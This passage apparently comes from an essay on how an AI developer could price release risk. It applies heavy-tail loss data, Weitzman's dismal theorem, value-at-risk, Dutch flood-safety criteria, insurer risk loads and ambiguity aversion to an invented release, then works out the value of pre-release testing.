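### Cyber losses

Cyberattacks provide the best data on a kind of harm that AI could increase. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) estimates tail indices from three databases of incidents since 2001. The first, from Advisen, had 111,253 incidents, but the financial loss was known for only 5,789. The second, from the software company SAS, supplied 2,123 cyber incidents that each cost more than $100,000. The third has counts of stolen records but no financial losses.

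On a graph with logarithmic scales, a Pareto tail is a straight line when losses are plotted against their rank, and its slope gives the index. The fit uses only the largest losses:

| Kind of incident | Tail index | 95% interval | Losses used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, Advisen | 0.90 | 0.63 to 1.17 | 87 |
| Negligent, Advisen | 0.64 | 0.33 to 0.94 | 34 |
| Malicious, SAS | 0.97 | 0.64 to 1.29 | 67 |
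| Negligent, SAS | 1.15 | 0.66 to 1.64 | 43 |

Eling and colleagues conclude that cyber losses have an infinite mean and variance in most cases. Their evidence is stronger for the variance, because all four intervals for the tail index lie below 2, while three include 1. For malicious thefts of records, the index was 0.43, with an interval well below 1, but the cost per record tends to fall as breaches get larger.

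Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, reached a more reassuring conclusion from 60,985 losses that victims had reported to the French Gendarmerie. They estimated an index of 1.24, which implies a finite mean and an infinite variance, and gave a range of only 1.21 to 1.26. That range probably understates the uncertainty. It comes from refitting the model to ten samples that each kept 90% of the data, and an older method applied to the same losses gives an index of about 1.04, with an interval from 0.73 to 1.82. The victims also differ from those in the American databases, because the Gendarmerie covers rural areas and the outskirts of towns, where victims are mostly individuals and small businesses.

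A developer worried about C would want data on attacks that hit many companies at once. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to find more than 150 such events in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They measured each event by its number of victims, because claims don't show losses above a policy's limit. Their fit implies a tail index of 0.74. The largest event was the attack on users of the file-transfer program MOVEit, which they valued at $2 billion, a cautious upper estimate. They expect an event a hundred times as large, costing $200 billion, about every 206 years. On the same curve, a loss of C's size from any cause would occur roughly once a century.

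That estimate is very uncertain. When Henderson and colleagues refitted the curve to 10,000 random resamples of their events, the 206-year figure had a standard deviation of 621 years. Two other distributions, both with finite variance, fitted the data about as well as the Pareto: a log-normal, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, and a power law whose tail eventually drops off faster. Five years of claims can't show which is right, because the distributions differ mainly at event sizes no one has seen. Henderson and colleagues also suggest that people's reactions may limit the worst attacks. During the NotPetya attack of 2017, uninfected companies switched off their computers as the news spread.

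### Pandemics

Most developers' safety frameworks cover the risk of a model helping someone with biological weapons. The closest historical record for this risk is of natural epidemics. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) studied epidemics over the past 2,500 years and found that the number of deaths has an extremely heavy tail. The data include 72 epidemics, and a reply, *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), fitted a Pareto tail with an index of 0.344 to those that killed more than about 33,000 people. With an index that low, halving the assumed maximum would cut the mean death toll by more than a third.

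Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that deaths from an epidemic can have a Pareto tail even if the epidemic's growth rate has a thin tail. Suppose deaths after time *t* are *e*<sup>*rt*</sup> and the growth rate *r* exceeds any value *s* with probability *e*<sup>−*ks*</sup>, where *k* is a constant. The probability of more than *x* deaths is then *x*<sup>−*k*/*t*</sup>, a Pareto tail with index *k*/*t*. The index falls as the epidemic grows unchecked for longer. The same mathematics would apply to any harm that copies itself, such as a computer worm.

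The reply also found that a log-normal distribution fits all 72 epidemics very well. The log-normal gives the worst epidemics a lower probability than the Pareto does, and its mean is finite. Cirillo and Taleb also get a finite mean, though a large one, because they account for the fact that an epidemic can't kill more people than are alive. They convert deaths to a scale with no upper limit, estimate the tail there and convert the result back.

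### The dismal theorem

Economists studying climate change have argued over what to do about such tails. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman showed that under certain conditions the expected benefit of protecting the future against a catastrophe is infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

Like Jones, Weitzman used a curved utility function. In Weitzman's, the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people get poorer. If future consumption is *c*, its marginal value is *c*<sup>−η</sup>, where η measures risk aversion. If a disaster cuts consumption from 1 to *e*<sup>−*X*</sup>, the marginal value becomes *e*<sup>η*X*</sup>, which grows exponentially as the disaster gets worse. If *X* has a Pareto tail, the probability of a disaster falls only as a power of *X*, so the average of *e*<sup>η*X*</sup> is infinite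 whatever the tail index.

The heavy tail may come from ignorance alone. Even if *X* follows a bell curve, an analyst who must estimate the curve's width from limited data should use a distribution with a heavier, Pareto-like tail. Weitzman avoided the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, based on the value people place on their lives, but the answer then depended heavily on the minimum he chose.

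William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is heavy enough and the value of extra consumption rises without limit as people approach starvation. The second assumption implies that society should pay almost anything to remove even a tiny chance of extinction, which no society does. Nordhaus also argued that governments could learn about a climate disaster as it developed and change course, though this is less reassuring for an AI disaster that takes only days.

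Robert Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), also rejected the assumption that consumption can have unlimited value. With a limit on that value, the expected benefit is finite even when the distribution has a heavy tail. A thin-tailed distribution can then sometimes justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one. He added that climate change is only one of several possible catastrophes, and society can't spend nearly all its income on each.

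These replies remove the infinity, but the result then depends on a limit that someone has to choose. Jones's calculation of what society should spend on AI risk stays finite because it gives each death a fixed cost. A developer that puts a price on variance also has to choose a limit, which is the maximum loss.

### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

Banks and insurers often use risk measures that don't square the losses. The 99% value-at-risk is the loss the developer has at most a 1% chance of exceeding. For the invented release, it is $1.02 billion, the combined cost of A and B. It would be the same if C cost $1 trillion, because C falls entirely within the 1% of outcomes that the measure leaves out. European insurance rules use a 99.5% value-at-risk, according to *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026), but this would leave out C too. The 99.99% value-at-risk would be about $100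 billion.

Value-at-risk can therefore overstate progress. If the developer cut B's probability from 2% to 0.9%, the 99% value-at-risk would drop from $1.02 billion to $20 million, even though C would be as likely as before.

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes. For the invented release, C makes up 0.02 percentage points of that 1%, and outcomes with both A and B fill the rest:

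expected shortfall = (0.0002 × $100 billion + 0.0098 × $1.02 billion)/0.01 ≈ $3.0 billion

C contributes two thirds of this. Halving C's probability would lower expected shortfall by about $1 billion, while halving B's would lower it by only about $10 million.

Expected shortfall also depends much less than variance on the assumed maximum, provided the tail index is comfortably above 1. In the Pareto example with an index of 1.5, raising *M* from 10,000 to 1,000,000 increases expected shortfall from 62 to 64. With an index of 0.9, the same change increases it from about 760 to 2,080, because expected shortfall is an average of the worst losses and, like the mean, depends heavily on the assumed maximum when the index is below 1.

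### Limits on the probability of a large loss

If the index may be 1 or lower, as it may be for cyberattacks and pandemics, a developer can instead limit the probability of exceeding a given loss. *Pandemic risk*, a study of expected losses from influenza, similarly describes risk as the yearly probability of a pandemic worse than a given severity. For the invented release, the probability of losing more than $10 billion is 0.0002, however much C costs above that amount.

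Such a limit is most useful when any loss above the chosen level would be unacceptable, because it treats a loss of $11 billion and one of $11 trillion alike. A developer that cares about the difference could set several limits, allowing a lower probability for each larger loss. The chance of exceeding each level still depends on the tail index. With a minimum loss of 1, the chance of a loss above 1,000 is about 1 in 32,000 if the index is 1.5 and 1 in 500 if it is 0.9.

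### Reporting the assumed maximum

An article published by the American Academy of Actuaries reports that estimates of extreme cyber losses can vary tenfold with assumptions about disruption and recovery, and recommends testing how much each assumption matters. A developer can do this for the maximum loss by recalculating every measure with several values. Suppose C would cost at least $33 billion, with a tail index of 1.5, so that its average cost without a maximum would be $100 billion. The results for the whole release are:

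| Largest possible loss from C | Expected loss | Standard deviation | 99% value-at-risk | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $46 million | $1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | $2.6 billion |
| $10 trillion | $49 million | $3.3 billion | $1.0 billion | $2.9 billion |
| $100 trillion | $50 million | $6.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $3.0 billion |

Raising the assumed maximum a hundredfold increases the expected loss by less than a tenth and the expected shortfall by about an eighth, but it multiplies the variance by 12. If the developer's budget changes a lot from one row to the next, the budget depends largely on that assumption.

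The developer should repeat the exercise with a lower index. With an index of 0.9 and the same minimum, raising the maximum from $1 trillion to $100 trillion would nearly double the expected loss, from $56 million to $104 million, and would raise expected shortfall from $3.6 billion to $8.4 billion. The developer should also give a reason for the maximum it chooses, such as the value of everything an attack could reach, because a future loss could exceed the largest on record.

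## Choosing how much weight variance gets

A developer that has settled on a maximum loss, which determines the standard deviation, still has to decide how much it would pay to reduce that standard deviation. This price is its variance weight. Economists, Dutch flood engineers and insurers have each worked out a weight for their own purposes. The hypothetical release has a mean loss of $50 million and a standard deviation of $1,421 million. Depending on which of these weights the developer uses, this spread adds between $0.8 million and $4.3 billion to the mean.

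### Expected utility

Economists usually derive the weight on variance from a utility function *u* of wealth, curved like the one in Jones's model, so that losing a dollar lowers utility more than gaining one raises it. The cost of a risk is the certain payment that would leave the decision-maker as badly off as bearing the risk. This payment equals the expected loss plus a risk premium.

For small risks, the premium has a simple formula, the Arrow-Pratt approximation. Losses above and below the mean cancel out on average, so the risk lowers average utility only because the curve bends, by about half the bend (−*u*″) times the variance. Paying a certain premium lowers utility by the premium times the slope (*u*′). Setting the two equal gives

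premium ≈ ½ × (−*u*″/*u*′) × variance

The ratio −*u*″/*u*′ is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion. Economists often set it to *R*/*W*, where *W* is wealth and *R*, relative risk aversion, is a constant. With *R* = 2, halving someone's wealth makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them. Kenneth Arrow argued for an *R* of around one, according to *How safe is safe enough?* (Jongejan, 2008), a thesis on Dutch industrial and flood safety.

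For a firm worth $1 trillion with *R* = 2, the coefficient is 0.000002 per million dollars. The premium on the invented release is ½ × 0.000002 × 2,019,300, or about $2 million, so the firm would treat the release as costing $52 million. Diversified shareholders would probably want the firm to add an even smaller premium.

The approximation fails when a loss could take most of the firm's wealth. For event C alone, the exact premium with *R* = 2 compares with the formula as follows:

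| Firm's wealth | Premium from the formula | Exact premium |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $2.0 million | $2.2 million |
| $200 billion | $10 million | $20 million |
| $110 billion | $18 million | $200 million |
| $101 billion | $20 million | $1,960 million |

A firm with exactly $100 billion would give up all its wealth to avoid C, because this utility function makes losing everything infinitely bad. The infinity in Weitzman's dismal theorem arises in the same way. A developer whose wealth is close to the size of C should therefore calculate the utility of each outcome directly, and the result will depend mostly on how bad it thinks bankruptcy would be.

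### The Dutch criterion and its limit lines

The Dutch criterion that counts both the mean and the standard deviation comes from the TAW, the committee that advised the Dutch government on flood defences. If *N* is the number of people an activity kills in a year across the whole country, the criterion is

E(*N*) + *k*σ(*N*) ≤ 100β

where σ is the standard deviation, *k* is an index of risk aversion with a proposed value of 3, and β is a policy factor that depends on how voluntary the activity is. TU Delft lists values of β from 100 for mountaineering to 0.1 for flooding and 0.01 for living near a factory. The limit for floods is therefore 10 and the limit for factories is 1.

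With *k* = 3, the installation that kills one person once a century scores 0.01 + 3 × 0.0995, or about 0.31. The one that kills a hundred people once in ten thousand years scores 0.01 + 3 × 1.00, or 3.01, about ten times as much. The textbook's table lists the standard deviations as 0.0099 and 0.995, which would make the second score about 75 times the first.

If the developer applied the same formula to money, the invented release would score $50 million + 3 × $1,421 million, or about $4.3 billion. No one has proposed paying that much. The TAW meant its formula to cap deaths from a whole national activity, not to price one company's risk. *Some considerations of an acceptable level of risk in the Netherlands* (Vrijling, 1985) describes how the committee also inferred from accident statistics which risks society apparently accepts. Jongejan calls this kind of inference controversial because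 it assumes that people ought to accept the risks they have lived with.

The criterion also leads to a rule for single installations. Suppose a thousand independent factories each have a small probability *p* of killing *n* people. The standard deviation for each is about *n*√*p*, and for all of them together it is √1000 times that. With *k* = 3 and β = 0.03, and ignoring the mean, the criterion requires

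3 × √1000 × *n*√*p* ≤ 3, or *p* ≤ 0.001/*n*²

The Netherlands uses this limit for chemical plants. It forms a line on a graph of probability against number of deaths. Engineers call such a line risk-neutral if an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as unlikely, and risk-averse if it must be a hundred times as unlikely, as it must be here.

B and C lie on the same risk-neutral line, because C's loss is a hundred times as large and a hundredth as likely. A risk-averse line that only just allowed B would limit C to a probability of one in 500,000, which is a hundredth of C's actual probability.

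Jongejan shows that limit lines are hard to reconcile with expected utility. If the developer eliminated C, a decision-maker who cared about total risk would accept a somewhat higher probability of B, but a fixed line doesn't allow this. Compliance also depends on how activities are divided. A chemical company can sometimes meet the limit by splitting a plant into smaller legal entities, and a developer could do the same by counting one launch as ten regional releases, each with a tenth of C's probability.

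In Jongejan's example of a 25-kilometre road for dangerous goods, the authorities would approve the road if every kilometre just met the risk limit, but reject it if one kilometre exceeded the limit fivefold and the other 24 were very safe. The second road would be safer overall. The authorities don't always enforce such limits. They let Schiphol airport exceed the limit for industrial sites because complying would have cost too much.

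### What insurers charge

Insurers add a risk load to the expected claims when they set a premium. Mango explains a method from the actuary Rodney Kreps, which starts from the capital an insurer must hold against a bad year. The insurer wants its capital and the risk load *r* together to cover *z* standard deviations, so it needs capital of *z*σ − *r*. Its owners want a yearly return *y* on that capital, which the risk load has to provide:

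*r* = *y*(*z*σ − *r*), so *r* = σ × *yz*/(1 + *y*)

With a return of 20% and *z* = 2, the load is about a third of the standard deviation. For the hypothetical release, that is about $470 million, nearly ten times the expected loss.

The choice of *z* = 2 comes from the bell curve, on which a result more than two standard deviations above the mean has a probability of 2.3%. Losses on the invented release don't follow a bell curve. Only C would exceed two standard deviations, and it has a probability of 0.02%. But if C happened, the insurer would have less than $3 billion to pay a $100 billion claim.

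The $470 million also applies only to an insurer with no other customers. Under Kreps's method, the insurer charges each customer for how much that customer adds to the standard deviation of its whole business. If the insurer already had independent risks with a standard deviation of $10 billion, the release would add only about $100 million to that standard deviation, and the load would be $33 million.

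Meyers, the actuary whose variance formulas Mango uses, charges for variance instead. He sets the weight at *yz*² divided by twice the average capital of the competing insurers. If that average were $1 trillion, the weight would be 0.0000004 per million dollars and the load on the release would be $0.8 million, close to the $2 million that expected utility gives for a firm of the same size. Much of the apparent disagreement between economists and insurers therefore comes from different assumptions about how much wealth is available to absorb the loss.

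### Why variance and standard deviation scale so differently

| Rule | Charge for the spread | Mean plus charge |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss only | $0 | $50 million |
| Expected utility, $1 trillion firm, *R* = 2 | $2 million | $52 million |
| Kreps, no other customers | $470 million | $520 million |
| TAW formula applied to money | $4,263 million | $4,313 million |

A charge for variance and a charge for standard deviation respond differently to the probability and the size of a loss. For a single event with probability *p* and loss *L*, the expected-utility premium as a share of the mean is

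(1 − *p*)*LR*/(2*W*)

For a rare event, this share depends almost entirely on the size of the loss relative to the firm's wealth. C would cost a $1 trillion firm a tenth of its wealth, so with *R* = 2 the premium adds 10% to C's mean loss. B would cost the same firm a thousandth of its wealth, so the premium adds 0.1% to B's mean loss.

The standard deviation as a share of the mean is

√((1 − *p*)/*p*)

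The ratio of standard deviation to mean doesn't depend on the size of the loss. C's ratio is 71 because C is a one-in-5,000 event, and it would still be 71 if C cost only $100. Someone who applied the TAW formula to a one-in-5,000 chance of losing $100 would pay more than $4 to avoid an expected loss of two cents. Few people would do that, and a company has even less reason to. A weight on standard deviation may suit a regulator comparing disasters, but it works badly as a general rule for pricing losses of any size.

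A charge for standard deviation also depends on how many releases the developer assesses together. For a hundred independent releases like the invented one, the TAW charge would total $426 billion if the developer assessed each separately and $43 billion if it assessed them as a group. The charge for variance would be about $200 million either way, because the variances of independent releases add up.

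Either charge still depends on the assumed maximum loss. In the version of C with a Pareto tail, raising the maximum from $1 trillion to $100 trillion would raise the TAW figure from about $5 billion to $18 billion. With the higher maximum, the Arrow-Pratt formula would be useless to a $1 trillion firm, because the largest losses would exceed its wealth.

### When a rule makes a certain loss look better

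A sensible rule shouldn't favour a certain loss over a chance of the same loss. A rule that scores each option by its mean loss plus three standard deviations can do this. It gives a certain loss of 100 a score of 100, because there is no spread, and a 50% chance of losing 100 a score of 50 + 3 × 50, or 200. A developer that followed the rule would choose the certain loss, even though the gamble can never turn out worse and has a 50% chance of losing nothing.

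Event A has this form. It has a 50% chance of costing $20 million, and the rule values that risk at $40 million. A developer following the rule would therefore rather cause A deliberately, and lose $20 million for certain, than leave it to chance.

The reversal occurs whenever the probability is above 1/(1 + *k*²), where *k* is the weight on the standard deviation. With *k* = 3, that is any probability between 10% and certainty. B and C have probabilities well below 10%, so the rule gives them values far smaller than the losses they could cause. With Kreps's weight of 0.33, the reversal occurs only above 90%.

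A weight on variance can have the same defect only when the weight times the probability times the loss exceeds 1. For the $1 trillion firm, the loss would have to exceed its entire wealth. Expected utility calculated in full never produces the reversal, because more money always means more utility. Financial economists have developed "monotone" versions of mean-variance preferences that avoid the reversal, and *Time-consistent portfolio selection with monotone mean-variance preferences* (2025) applies them to investment. A developer that wants a standard-deviation rule could more simply exclude common events such as A from the rule and count them at their expected loss.

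### A separate weight for not knowing the probability

All of these rules give the same answer whether the developer knows that C has a probability of 0.0002 or gets that figure by averaging over competing accounts, because the total variance is the same. Many people do care about the difference. In a 1961 thought experiment, Daniel Ellsberg offered a bet on drawing a ball of a chosen colour from one of two urns. One contains red and black balls in equal numbers, and the other contains them in an unknown mixture. Most people prefer the urn with the known mixture, even though they have no reason to think the odds in the other are worse, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion.

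Maccheroni, Marinacci and Ruffino (2013), in *Alpha as Ambiguity*, extended the Arrow-Pratt approximation to cover it. For a loss *X* and an unknown true hypothesis *H*, their criterion amounts to

cost = E[*X*] + (λ/2)Var(*X*) + (θ/2)Var(E[*X* | *H*])

The coefficient λ measures ordinary risk aversion and applies to the total variance. The coefficient θ measures extra aversion to ambiguity and applies only to the variance of expected loss. Bäuerle and MacKay (2026), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Ambiguous Financial Markets with Learning*, write the same criterion with one weight on the average variance and a larger weight on the variance of expected loss. In the notation above, these weights are λ/2 and (λ + θ)/2.

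In the hidden-fault case, with a 2% chance of a fault that gives C a probability of 1%, the variance of expected loss is 19,600. If θ were the same as the $1 trillion firm's λ, 0.000002 per million dollars, ambiguity would add only about $20,000. For ambiguity to add $20 million, which would double C's expected loss, θ would have to be about 0.002, a thousand times as large.

The table applies θ = 0.002 to the four states of belief that have the same total variance. For comparison, it gives the expected loss from C under the worst hypothesis, which a more cautious school of economists would use.

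| What the developer believes about C's probability | Ambiguity charge, θ = 0.002 | Expected loss if the worst hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 0.0002 | $0 | $20 million |
| It is 0 or 0.0004, equally likely | $0.4 million | $40 million |
| It is 0.01 if there is a fault (2% chance), otherwise 0 | $20 million | $1 billion |
| It is 1 if there is a fault (0.02% chance), otherwise 0 | $2 billion | $100 billion |

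Bäuerle and MacKay note that some economists find the worst-case approach too pessimistic because it ignores how likely each hypothesis is. A developer that used this approach could never release a model if anyone could describe a disastrous hypothesis with a probability above zero. The criterion with θ avoids this problem but requires someone to choose θ.

Small bets can make a thousandfold gap between θ and λ look reasonable, even though it sounds absurd. Suppose a person with $300,000 would pay $3 less for a chance to win $100 from the unknown urn than from the known one. If they consider every mixture equally likely, the variance of their expected winnings is about 833, which implies a θ of 0.0072 per dollar. Multiplying θ by their wealth gives about 2,200. For the $1 trillion firm, with a θ of 0.002 per million dollars, the same product is 2,000, so the firm would be about as averse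 to ambiguity, relative to wealth, as this person.

But small bets also make people look extremely averse to ordinary risk. Someone with the same wealth who turns down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 would have a relative risk aversion of at least 270, and no one recommends that a company use such a high figure for large risks. Ellsberg's bet is probably no better a guide to θ.

A large θ can also bring back the preference for sure losses. If the developer thought there was a 2% chance that its model was bound to cause C, the expected loss would be $2 billion and the ambiguity charge with θ = 0.002 would be $196 billion. The total is nearly twice the damage C could do.

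Even so, this term is the only part of any of these rules that gives a developer a reason to pay for knowledge as such. A test that revealed whether the fault was there would remove the ambiguity charge whatever the result. The developer might also respond to ambiguity by taking less risk. Bäuerle and MacKay found that, among investors who don't know the average return on shares and learn about it from prices, the ambiguity-averse ones generally put less money into shares. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a smaller release or none.

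### The case for counting only the mean

Arrow and Robert Lind gave the best-known argument for ignoring variance in 1970. If *n* people share a risk equally, each bears 1/*n* of the loss and therefore 1/*n*² of the variance. The premium each would pay to avoid that variance also shrinks to 1/*n*² of the original, so the *n* premiums together come to 1/*n* of the original. As *n* grows, the total premium approaches zero and only the expected loss remains. Gardner (1979), in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, quotes them as stressing that the result comes from spreading each risk among many people, not from pooling many different projects.

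The effect is large for C. If 340 million Americans shared the $100 billion loss equally, each would lose $294. With wealth of $300,000 each and *R* = 2, their risk premiums would total about $20,000, a thousandth of C's $20 million expected loss. On this argument, a government assessing the release would use the expected loss and ignore variance.

Foldes and Rees (1977), in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, argued that the theorem applies only in "extremely restricted" circumstances. Losses often fall on small groups, and Arrow and Lind assumed that the government would compensate them in full. Suppose C instead cost a million people $100,000 each and no one compensated them. Their premiums would total about $10 million, half the expected loss and 500 times the premium when everyone shares the loss.

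Some benefits and harms don't get smaller for each person as more people share them. Foldes and Rees give the example of public goods, such as national defence. The same is true of harms like polluted air, and a death can't be spread across a population of 340 million either.

The theorem also requires the loss to be independent of people's other income. If C could happen only in a slump that had already cut everyone's wealth by a fifth, each dollar lost would hurt about 1.56 times as much as usual (with *R* = 2). C's expected loss would then be equivalent to $31 million, however many people shared it. Foldes and Rees add that taxes can create such a link where there was none, because a government that pays for a disaster has to raise taxes or cut spending. *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem* likewise restricts the result to risks that are independent of the economy as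 a whole. According to Jongejan, the Dutch committee that set rules for valuing public investments accepted this objection and added a premium that depends on how closely a project's returns follow national consumption.

Insurance provides another argument for using the mean. If a company can buy full cover at a fair premium, a risk costs it only the expected loss, however risk-averse it is. Jongejan points out that risk-neutral cost-benefit studies implicitly assume such insurance exists. It doesn't exist for C, because no commercial insurer would cover more than about a fifth of the damage.

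The Dutch limit line for chemical plants is risk-averse about deaths, but the cost-benefit analyses behind Dutch flood defences value deaths linearly. If one death counts as €1 million, a hundred count as €100 million. Jongejan calculates that a quadratic rule would raise the value for a hundred deaths to €10 billion, and that deaths could then dominate the results for flood defences.

Supporters of giving large accidents extra weight argue that such accidents damage a community's ability to function, socially and economically, in a way that many small accidents don't. This is a good reason to count more harm, but not necessarily to count variance. If C would also cause $50 billion of disruption that the developer had left out, the developer should enter C as a $150 billion loss, which raises the mean to $30 million. Other people can check the $50 billion estimate against evidence about past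 disasters, but they can't check a variance weight in the same way.

The weight may also matter less than one would expect from the argument over it. In Jongejan's example of a dike, a flood would cost €10 billion and each extra metre of height costs €25 million. The best height is 5.5 metres if the government is risk-neutral and about 6 metres if it gives the flood's cost five times the weight. With a relative risk aversion of 2 and a flood that takes 75% of people's wealth, the best height is 5.9 metres. The differences are small because each extra metre makes a flood about 28 times less likely, so half a metre offsets a fivefold increase in the weight.

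Even a risk-neutral government would have reason to err on the side of building this dike too high. Building it a metre above the best height would waste about €18 million, while building it a metre below would cost about €178 million in extra flood damage, after subtracting the savings on construction. A developer could make the same argument for testing only if testing reduced the risk as reliably as a dike does.

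### Whether risk aversion leads to more prevention

Whether a more risk-averse developer would spend more on prevention depends on what the spending does. In 1972, Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished between self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller, and self-protection, which makes it less likely. Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, showed that greater risk aversion increases spending on self-insurance but not necessarily on self-protection.

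The developer could find and fix faults, which might halve C's probability, or add a safeguard that would limit the damage to $20 billion. The table gives the most the developer would pay for each, assuming constant absolute risk aversion.

| Risk aversion, per $ million | To halve C's probability | To hold C's damage to $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $16 million |
| 0.000002 | $11 million | $18 million |
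| 0.0001 | $5.2 billion | $16.9 billion |
| 0.001 | $0.7 billion | $80 billion |

As the developer becomes more risk-averse, the amount in the last column keeps rising, but the amount for halving the probability eventually falls. C can still happen after its probability is halved, and the developer would then lose $100 billion plus whatever it spent on prevention. An extremely risk-averse developer thinks about little except that outcome, so it becomes reluctant to spend money that would make it worse. It will still spend more on a safeguard that limits the damage, because that reduces the loss if C happens.

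The $1 trillion firm is in the second row. The fall begins only at some level of risk aversion higher than the third row's, where the firm's relative risk aversion would already be 100, fifty times the usual figure. For an event as rare as C, any plausible degree of risk aversion makes a developer willing to pay more than a risk-neutral developer would for tests that lead to fixes, though in this case only about 10% more.

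Risk aversion is more likely to reduce spending on common faults. Cutting the probability of a $20 million loss from 0.8 to 0.5 lowers the expected loss by $6 million but raises the variance from 64 to 100, because variance is highest when the probability is 0.5. A developer willing to pay to reduce variance would therefore pay slightly less than $6 million for this improvement. In 2005, Louis Eeckhoudt and Christian Gollier found a related effect for prudent people, meaning those who save more when their future is less certain. If a risk-neutral person would spend just enough to reduce the probability of a loss to one half, a prudent person would spend less, to keep more money in case the loss happens anyway.

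## What a round of testing buys

Tests prevent losses only if the developer acts on the results. It can repair the faults that testers find, and it can use the results to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Suppose testers find a bug that accounts for a fifth of event A's probability. Fixing it lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.4 and reduces the expected loss by $2 million, even if the release date and safeguards are already settled. In that case, though, such repairs are the only benefit the developer gets from the tests.

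### Perfect information about the hidden fault

In the hidden-fault version of C, the model has a 2% chance of a fault that raises the expected loss from zero to $1 billion, so the average is $20 million. Suppose retraining part of the model for $100 million would remove any such fault. A risk-neutral developer that doesn't know whether the fault is there wouldn't pay $100 million to avoid an expected loss of $20 million, so it would release the model without retraining it.

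If it knew for certain, it would pay for the repair only when the fault was there. Its expected cost would be 2% of $100 million, or $2 million. The value of perfect information is the improvement:

$20 million − $2 million = $18 million

This calculation includes no penalty for variance. A risk-neutral developer would pay up to $18 million to learn about the fault because the expected loss is uncertain and the answer would change what the developer does.

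No real test is perfect, so $18 million is the most that any test for this fault could be worth. Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, uses perfect information only as a ceiling and separately calculates what one could learn from a specific experiment. In one invented case, an AI agent issues refunds. A trial run in which its decisions have no effect would not show how much money it would save, but it would show how often the agent makes mistakes, which may be worth paying for.

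### An imperfect test for the fault

The value of imperfect information is the same kind of improvement, allowing for the test's mistakes. Suppose a test detects 80% of faulty models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones.

| Test result | Fault | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| No alarm | 0.4% | 93.1% |

The test raises an alarm 6.5% of the time, and about a quarter of alarms are genuine. After an alarm, the expected loss from releasing the model unrepaired is about $246 million, which is more than the repair costs. Averaged over all tested models, repairs cost $6.5 million and missed faults cost $4 million. The expected total is $10.5 million with the test, compared with $20 million without it, so the test is worth $9.5 million.

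If the test detected only 30% of faults, about 11% of alarms would be genuine. The expected loss after an alarm would be $109 million, barely more than the cost of repair, and the test would be worth only $0.5 million. Below a detection rate of about 27%, the developer should ignore the alarms, so the test would be worth nothing.

As long as an alarm justifies the repair, the value of the test in millions of dollars is

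18*d* − 98*f*

where *d* is the share of faults it detects and *f* is the share of sound models for which it gives a false alarm. Raising detection by one percentage point is worth $180,000. Cutting false alarms by one point is worth $980,000, because sound models are 49 times as common as faulty ones.

For the same reason, the developer should follow up alarms before acting on them. If a second run of the test makes mistakes independently of the first, running it after an alarm is worth about $27 million, mostly because it can prevent a needless repair. Running it again after a clear result is worth nothing, because even if the second run gave an alarm, the chance of a fault would be only 6%, too low to justify spending $100 million.

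### When information is worth nothing

The value of information depends on what the developer already believes and what it can do. The table gives the value of perfect information for the four states of belief from the earlier comparison, assuming a repair would remove the whole risk of C.

| What the developer believes about C's probability | Repair costs $100 million | Repair costs $10 million |
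|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 0.0002 | $0 | $0 |
| It is 0 or 0.0004, equally likely | $0 | $5 million |
| It is 0.01 if there is a fault (2% chance), otherwise 0 | $18 million | $9.8 million |
| It is 1 if there is a fault (0.02% chance), otherwise 0 | $20 million | $10 million |

Information is worth more in the lower rows, where the variance of expected loss is larger. In the second row, even the worst test result would put the expected loss at $40 million, which wouldn't justify a $100 million repair.

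With the $10 million repair, a developer without a test would repair the model as a precaution. A clear test result lets the developer skip a needless repair, so the test lowers costs rather than improving safety.

If instead the fault could not be repaired, the developer could avoid the loss only by cancelling a release worth $300 million in profit. Perfect information would then be worth $14 million, which is 2% of the $700 million difference between the fault's expected loss and that profit. If the release were worth $2 billion, a risk-neutral developer would go ahead even if it knew about the fault, so the information would be worth nothing.

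The value of testing also depends on whose losses the developer counts. Suppose it counts only its own and can lose at most $10 billion. Its expected loss from a faulty model is then $100 million, the same as the price of the larger repair, so the developer has no reason to look for the fault.

### What a clean result proves

If a model fails at a true rate *q*, the chance that *n* independent trials all pass is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence. For large *n*,

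upper bound ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be 1%. Testers would need 15,000 clean trials to lower the bound to 1 in 5,000.

C also has a probability of 1 in 5,000, but that is per release, and testers can repeat only conversations. If 15,000 test conversations pass, a model that holds a billion conversations after release could still fail in 200,000 of them. Most of those failures might be harmless, but the test wouldn't show how many were. Bounding the rate at one failure per billion conversations would require three billion test conversations without a failure. At about $1.84 per attempt, the average in the Hugging Face benchmark figures, 15,000 attempts would cost about $28,000 and three billion would cost $5.5 billion, though short questions would cost much less.

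A clean result is more informative if the developer knows how often a fault would show up. Suppose a model with the hidden fault misbehaves visibly once in 10,000 attempts, and a sound model never does.

| Attempts | Chance of detecting a fault | Chance of a fault after a clean result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.8% | $1.7 million |
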